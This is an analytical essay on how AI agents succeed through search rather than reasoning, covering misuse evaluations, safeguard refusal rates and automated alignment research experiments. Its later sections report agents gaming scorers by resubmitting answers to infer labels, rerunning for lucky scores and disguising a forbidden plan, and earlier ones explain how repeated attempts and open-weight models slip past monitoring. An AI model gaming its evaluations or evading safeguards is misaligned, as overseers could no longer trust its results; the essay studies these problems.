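In biology, a single test may take days or weeks, and it may fail because of poor laboratory technique rather than a bad idea. At one test a week, an agent that needs a thousand tests would take about 19 years. Unreliable tests make this worse, because false successes in a long search can outnumber real ones.

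Agents can still help people with the parts of biology done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that written benchmarks don't capture the hands-on skill needed to carry out a laboratory procedure.

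Slow feedback protects well against search, but less well against an agent with well-founded ideas about what will work. If such an agent needed ten tests instead of a thousand, the 19 years would shrink to ten weeks. The distinction therefore matters more in biology than in software, where an actor can often run all thousand tests. The protection would also weaken if computer models became accurate enough to replace most laboratory tests, even if the agents did not improve.

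### Ten attempts against five thousand

An evaluator usually has a smaller budget per task than a determined actor. Suppose an agent succeeds at a harmful task in 0.1% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and each costs $10, the average in AISI's tests.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Cost of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | $100 |
| 100 | 9.5% | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | $10,000 |
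| 5,000 | 99.3% | $50,000 |

An evaluator who allows ten attempts will almost certainly see ten failures and may report that the agent can't do the task. An actor who uses the same agent with 5,000 attempts and a checker will almost certainly succeed, and can stop at the first success, after spending about $10,000 on average. The evaluator would be wrong to treat ten failures as evidence of inability, because at the 95% confidence level they are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

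Real success rates can be nearly this low. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a test in which models tried to turn known browser crashes into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 2 of 250 trials, and Mythos Preview in 181. At Opus 4.6's rate, ten trials would have about an 8% chance of producing any success. Anthropic removed some of the browser's protections for this test, so the rates against a complete browser would probably be lower.

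The table also depends on attempts being independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-copies of one attempt, varied attempts and attempts that adapt to earlier failures produce different curves, and recommends fixing the number of attempts before testing begins. As with lists of open problems, the 0.1% might also be an average over a few targets that the agent always beats and many that it never beats. In that case, 5,000 attempts at one chosen target will probably all fail, but a criminal who would accept any victim could try 5,000 different targets and have the same 99.3% chance of at least one success. A threat model should therefore specify whether the actor needs a particular target.

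When evaluators can't run thousands of attempts, they can get more information from each one. AISI divides The Last Ones into 32 steps, so evaluators can tell an agent that regularly gets most of the way through from one that fails at the start. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did, and then extrapolated from the riskiest prompts in a small sample. Its forecasts for 90,000 prompts, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. This method predicts how often a model will reveal something it can already produce, and nobody has shown that it predicts success on long, difficult tasks as well.

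### Too much credit for one success

The opposite error is to credit the agent with a general ability because of one expensive success. Suppose a laboratory pays for all 5,000 attempts and publishes only the best one. A reader might conclude that the agent could do equally well in a field without a checker. Restrictions based on that conclusion could burden legitimate researchers in that field while doing little about the real danger, which is cheap trials in other fields.

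Irregular's proposed measure, cost per success, helps to avoid this by dividing the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. The run in which Mythos Preview found the serious flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight: "Like any search process, we can't know in advance which run will succeed." Anyone who wanted to find that particular flaw would have had to budget closer to the full $20,000.

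Repeated success is much stronger evidence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. It formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built its own tools. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though it might have succeeded with a larger budget. Twelve successes in a row imply a success rate of at least 78% at the 95% confidence level, so GPT-6.2 Astra did not depend on one lucky run out of many.

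It could still have searched a lot within each run, since the median run lasted 15.4 hours and an agent inside a computer network can usually tell quickly whether a step has worked. The result is good evidence that it can attack networks of this kind, but weak evidence about tasks without such feedback. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even within software security, reliable success on one test doesn't carry over to every task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none of those rated elite.

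### Noticing an attempt from its failures

Search produces many failures, and each one gives somebody a chance to notice. Suppose the company that runs the model has a 1% chance of noticing each failed attempt and blocks the user when it does. A user whose attempts each have a 0.1% chance of success has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being blocked. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, that rises to 99%. Monitoring that stops most users who rely on search would therefore do almost nothing against those whose agents succeed within a few attempts.

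This works only if the company connects the failures to one another. OpenAI says its safeguards are now better at assessing several conversations together, and that it applies broader monitoring to accounts it considers higher-risk. It also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of prompts designed to get around its cyber safeguards. If every try were independent, there would still be a 59% chance that at least one of ten would get through, so a safeguard that assesses each request separately is weak against repeated attempts.

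Often nobody else can see an actor's failed attempts. An actor with a copy of the target software can test attacks on it privately, so the target's owner sees only the final attempt. An actor who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, also avoids the model company's monitoring. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Failed laboratory work is harder to hide because it uses up materials and staff time.

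Newer models may also leave fewer separate failed attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from parallel attempts, and three of the newest did better on a set of mathematics problems with one long attempt than with ten shorter ones. A company would then have to look for failed steps within a single session, where reading the agent's reasoning helps only if that reasoning is faithful.

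A long series of failures is evidence of search, but not of bad intent. Carlini and colleagues' thousand runs might look like an attack to an automatic monitor, although the researchers were trying to get the flaws fixed. In the Zero Energy tests, no security staff were watching the network, so the results don't show whether anyone would have noticed the agents' failures.

### Whether only the result matters

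One could object that the distinction makes no practical difference, because a break-in does the same damage whether the agent reasoned its way in or tried 5,000 things. OpenAI's definition of its Critical risk level for cybersecurity is close to this view. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal and no further help. The definition, as OpenAI stated it in August 2026, mentions neither the cost nor the number of attempts.

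The objection is right about harms that an agent can already cause cheaply and reliably. Companies with networks like the one in Zero Energy need better defences whatever the explanation. It also holds for a government that wants one result so badly that the difference between $168 and $50,000 hardly matters.

For most other actors, access depends on cost. The 2025 post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that when a model is expensive to run at full strength, fewer people can misuse it. But it also estimates that running costs fall about tenfold a year, which would bring a $50,000 search down to $5,000 within a year and $500 within two. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring performance across a range of budgets, to show what almost anyone could do as well as what well-funded actors could.

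Search also affects which models the rules should cover. The EU's AI Act applies extra requirements to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that such thresholds become less useful when spending more on each task can make up for less training. An actor who needs only a few successes and can pay for many attempts at each then has more models to choose from. However, one reply to Ord's post argues that gains from search come quickly but soon level off unless the model itself improves.

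The choice of safeguards also depends on whether an agent succeeds through search or cross-domain reasoning. Limiting the number of attempts, or access to a good checker, can make search much harder. But these limits would barely slow an agent that succeeds on its first or second try, so a company would need to restrict who can use that agent for dangerous work.

Where evaluators can measure an agent's cost, number of attempts and dependence on feedback, these arguments mostly don't need a theory of how the agent thinks. But nobody can safely test an agent on the most dangerous biological tasks, so any forecast about them has to extrapolate from safer ones. An evaluator who thinks the agent's earlier successes came from search will expect it to stop succeeding where quick feedback is unavailable, while one who thinks it can adapt methods from other fields has much less reason to expect this.

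## What the distinction changes for automating alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Many researchers want agents to do much of this research, because human researchers are slow and few, while AI labour could soon speed up the development of more capable models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of agents studies the next. The work ends in an estimate of how likely the new model is to pursue hidden goals, which people use to decide whether to deploy the model.

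Search works only where a checker can score the candidates. The plan to automate alignment research therefore depends on how much of that research a checker can score reliably, and on whether success at the scored part is evidence of ability at the rest.

### Which tasks have a score

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (April 2025) divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" tasks, success means a higher score. In normal science, people test hypotheses by experiment. In conceptual research, people check answers mainly by thinking about them. Bowkis and colleagues use a similar scale, from crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, to fuzzy ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about those where human judgement is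 systematically wrong.

| Alignment task | How someone could check the result |
|---|---|
| Make a detector better at spotting lies in labelled examples | Count the correct answers |
| Find a training method that makes a model less likely to flatter users | Run benchmarks before and after training |
| Explain why that method works | Run further experiments and interpret them |
| Decide whether the benchmarks would expose a model that recognises tests | Mostly by argument |
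| Combine hundreds of studies into a probability that a new model is safe | Deploy the model, which may be too late |

Capabilities research has fewer tasks like the last two. A developer who wants a model to program better can measure that directly, but nobody can safely give a dangerous model real power to find out whether it will misuse that power. Alignment researchers therefore rely on proxy scores, which are measurable quantities used in place of what they want to know.

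### Nine agents and a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported on nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that worked on a task with a clear score. The task was to find ways to train a strong model when only a weaker model can label its training examples, which stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The weaker model had half a billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion. In the main test, the strong model had to choose the better of two chat replies.

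The score was the "performance gap recovered". If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would reach 80%, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

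In this comparison, the agents had far more working time than the two people and could invent new methods, while the people were tuning existing ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune against the test data, so the 0.97 is partly a product of selection.

When a method failed, the agents could read the training logs, find a fault such as a badly chosen setting, and rerun the method, so they were doing more than trying methods at random. They also did better without a fixed workflow, because they could test an idea with little compute before starting a full training run. These observations come from development work rather than controlled trials. In the main experiment, agents that each started from a different research direction improved faster and finished higher than agents without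 one, which soon converged on a few approaches. The researchers had supplied those directions, so part of the guidance came from them.

One successful method, which scored 0.78, treated the teacher's labels as messages sent over a noisy channel and estimated where errors were likely. Machine-learning researchers have long modelled mislabelled data this way, so the agent may have recalled the link to communications engineering rather than discovered it.

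The agents also raised their scores in ways the researchers had not predicted. On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they didn't need the teacher. On a programming task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, and grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them, because some models made fewer mistakes. Some agents trained with many random starting values and kept the result that happened to score highest. Others changed one answer at a time, resubmitted, and used the change in score to work out the correct labels for the questions they were least sure about.

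The shortcuts in mathematics and programming also worked on the harder test problems, so a common safeguard, testing a method on data that differ from the training data, didn't catch them. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two methods from the chat task on mathematics and programming. One improved results on both, and the other only on mathematics. They also tried the noisy-channel method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they elicited the larger model's knowledge poorly, so the method may still work at that scale.

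### What selection does to a score

Picking the highest of many scores exaggerates success even if nobody cheats. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus noise, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Quality and noise contribute equally to the spread, so on average only half of that score, 2.3, is quality.

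Testing the winner again with fresh noise gives an average of 2.3 and removes the exaggeration. Testing every candidate several times and averaging the results also leads to a better choice:

| Independent tests of each of 1,000 candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Perfect measurement | 3.2 | 3.2 |

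The number of candidates also affects what a score means. An agent that tries 1,000 of these candidates gets a best score of 4.6 on average. A second agent tries only ten but knows enough to start from an average quality of 1.5. Its best score averages 3.7, and its winner's quality averages 2.6. The second agent has found the better method, but a leaderboard would rank it below the first. Someone who knew only the two scores would pick the wrong method and overestimate how well the first agent could do without the score to guide it.

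Fresh tests of the same type don't help if a shortcut, rather than noise, inflates the score. For example, a model might pass a deception test by recognising the test's format. The method would benefit from the same shortcut on a second test, so it would score 4.6 again, although its quality is still 2.3. Only a test that doesn't reward the shortcut would reveal the difference, and somebody has to suspect that the shortcut exists to design one.

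More search can make this problem worse. If shortcuts vary three times as much as quality does, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates scores 10.2 on average, of which 1.0 is quality. Searching a million candidates raises the average score to 15.4, but only 1.5 of that is quality. Quality still rises in this example, but if the shortcuts made an AI model more dangerous, further search could lower quality.

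### Ten alignment failures and fresh tests

A second Anthropic experiment, published in August 2026, had more protection against both problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and power seeking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents could train a small model for about half an hour per method and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

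Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that it covered, and scores were combined so that a method earned nothing unless it improved every benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The improvements generally held on larger models and under Petri, an automated auditing tool from 2025 in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the response.

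These fresh tests are good at catching noise and narrow tricks, but they protect less against a proxy that measures the wrong thing. For power seeking, the hidden test used new games from the same benchmark, so it shared any mistake in how that benchmark defines power seeking. Petri was more independent because the auditor made up new situations, but it still depends on models to generate situations that test for the right dangers and to detect those dangers.

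For the human baseline, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues note that this biases the agents' figure upwards, and they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A benchmark with 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points when a model gets half of them right. Among 150 equally good methods, the luckiest would score about 9 points above average on that benchmark by chance.

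Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. The 20% averages six people's proposals, but the 85% averages only the best method from each of several runs. The same page also puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. That is still a clear lead, but the agents had the advantage of feedback.

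The methods were mostly variations on published work. On flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, a known technique. Starting agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference when 30 runs with such an idea were compared with 30 without one. As in TasteVal, choosing well among familiar methods seems to have been enough. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model judged to be novel, scores matched or beat the earlier ones. Petri results improved for power seeking but got worse for flattery.

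A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that the agents did not regard as cheating.

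The check for side effects was fairly weak. It rejected a method only if general ability fell by a statistically clear amount, roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. Training of this kind may often cause such losses, but a search that isn't rewarded for avoiding smaller losses is unlikely to prevent them.

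In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best data closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This setup is closer to the plan of using one generation to align the next. But the agent was now trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as a held-out test.

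### Good predictions and missing insights

These experiments can't show how agents do when a good score is not the real aim. In October, *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the score and the real aim separately. The benchmark has 26 research problems, of which ten are in neuroscience, seven in astrophysics, three each in plasma physics and computer science, two in geophysics and one in chemistry. An agent receives puzzling observations and, in most cases, a simulator or a library of simulations to investigate them with. It must propose a mechanism that explains the observations, write a program that uses the mechanism to make predictions, and record its experiments.

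The assessment has three parts. The first checks whether the mechanism violates basic assumptions of the field. The second runs the program on new data to measure how accurately it predicts. For the third, scientists wrote 306 yes-or-no questions about what a perfect mechanism would explain, such as why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched.

Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the answers independently. They could run further experiments but not change the agent's mechanism. They were to answer yes only if they could derive the insight from the mechanism step by step, without using their own knowledge of the subject.

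| | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Problems with a basic violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |
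| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came within two points of the human scientists on prediction but fell 27 and 40 points short on insight. Prediction accuracy and insight were only weakly correlated. When two agents differed on both measures for the same problem, the one with the more accurate predictions had the lower insight score about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% if the measures were unrelated.

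One geophysics problem shows the difference. The agents had to recover 15 properties of a river catchment from its streamflow, and were scored on their average error. Some properties can't be recovered from some records, such as the speed of surface runoff when the ground never overflowed. Fable 5.1 worked out that the best answer in such cases is the middle of the permitted range, because it limits the expected error. This is sensible statistics, and the agent explained when the data were uninformative, but the resulting number was not based on any information about the catchment.

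In other cases, experts who read the logs found that agents had adjusted a simulated nerve circuit until it gave the desired response, then presented the settings as an explanation. Fable 5.1 suggested that a plasma physics result came from a numerical limit in the simulator, but didn't change the limit to check. This resembles the untested hypotheses that Ríos-García and colleagues counted in agents' traces. The experts also found good practice, such as controls that ruled out a competing explanation.

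The comparison with people has several weaknesses. The human entries were the current state of research on each problem, which scientists had reached without a time limit, while each agent had four hours, 1,000 steps and one graphics processor. The agents averaged between 55 and 206 calls, so the step limit probably mattered less than the time limit. The questions also drew on findings from the same human research, which favours the human mechanisms, and an agent got no credit for discovering something the experts hadn't thought of.

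However, the agents' scores may be too high. Geng and colleagues report that experts found some of the judges' assessments too lenient. On one problem, the fusion expert preferred Fable 5.1's work to the other submissions, but put it closer to the level of a master's student than a researcher. Under a stricter rule that counted only insights the agent had stated and tested itself, Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. People didn't score every question, so we don't know how much of the gap depends on the judges.

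Part of the gap may reflect what the agents were trying to do. On two problems, Geng and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance, and insight's contribution to its combined score rose by 32.5 and 15.8 percentage points. The agent could evidently find more of the answers once it knew the questions. In new research, nobody has a list of such questions, and writing one may be the hardest part of the work.

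Only the three computer science problems concern language models. They cover how training changes a model's stated beliefs, how one model passes a preference to another through unrelated data, and which parts of a network carry out a behaviour. These problems are close to real alignment research, and agents tended to score low on both measures for them, but three problems are too few to support a firm conclusion about the field.

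### How far scored work can carry the rest

Carlsmith is optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and thinks much of the field fits this description. Agents could use that research to improve how people evaluate the rest. For instance, they could run thousands of experiments on how training generalises, or on whether people can spot errors in an AI's argument when a second AI criticises it. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith called this a "one-two punch", with empirical research first and conceptual research second. The agents would only need to be as good as the best human researchers and much faster.

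Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and worked on the April experiment, makes a related case in *Alignment is not solved*. Where there is no benchmark, people could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, and correct it until it is hard to exploit. The immediate goal would be a human-level researcher whose work experts can still read, rather than an aligned superintelligence. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Leike also argues developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Fable 5.1's jump in insight when it received the questions gives this approach some support.

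The agents' shortcuts are evidence for both sides. People found the shortcuts and used what they learned in April to design stricter tests in August, but those shortcuts were in tasks that had correct labels. With a scoring guide for a fuzzy question, people can correct only the errors they notice. An agent that submits many flawed arguments will probably get at least one past even a good reviewer, just as repeated attempts can get past safeguards against misuse. Training an agent on reviewers' approval has a similar effect, because it rewards whatever errors the reviewers miss.

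Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if the agents have no hidden goals. Later experiments usually correct scientific mistakes, but a mistaken assurance that a powerful model is safe might lead to its release before anyone finds the error. They also doubt that people could combine the evidence correctly. For example, a model might have even odds of being safe before ten studies each produce a result three times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If the studies are independent, the chance of danger falls to about 1 in 59,000. If all ten rest on one shared assumption and amount to a single study, it falls only to 1 in 4. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions, so agreement among thousands of them may add little evidence.

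A critic in the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research* questioned whether the easier half of the work can be separated from the harder half. The critic had found two papers with very different figures for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemical messengers. The critic believed that one measurement depended on an unstated false assumption, whereas a strict empiricist might conclude that the answer varies with the method. Finding such an assumption takes conceptual work, even though both papers look like ordinary experimental science. In a reply to another comment, Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, and considers limits on the pace of development important for that reason.

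Easy scores may also draw effort away from harder questions. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, call this the McNamara fallacy, in which institutions measure what is easy to measure and treat the rest as unimportant. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%. That study covers the natural sciences and can't establish that AI caused the whole difference in output. Still, an alignment team whose agents can raise a benchmark score overnight will be tempted to choose problems that have benchmarks.

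The evidence supports Carlsmith's first step better than his second. Agents can already cheaply improve alignment methods that are judged by a score, and people can use those methods after testing them on new tasks and at full scale. The experiments don't show that the same agents can judge whether a score measures the danger, since guided search among known techniques could explain most of their success.

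Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test that judgement directly. A laboratory could take a research project that finished after a model's training cutoff, give an agent the notes and code from partway through, and compare its conclusions with what the researchers later found. It could also ask non-experts to use agents on questions that only experts can judge, then have experts mark the results. A separate team could have an agent plant errors in a collection of papers to see which kinds reviewers miss. All of these tests require a known answer, so they leave out questions that nobody has yet settled.
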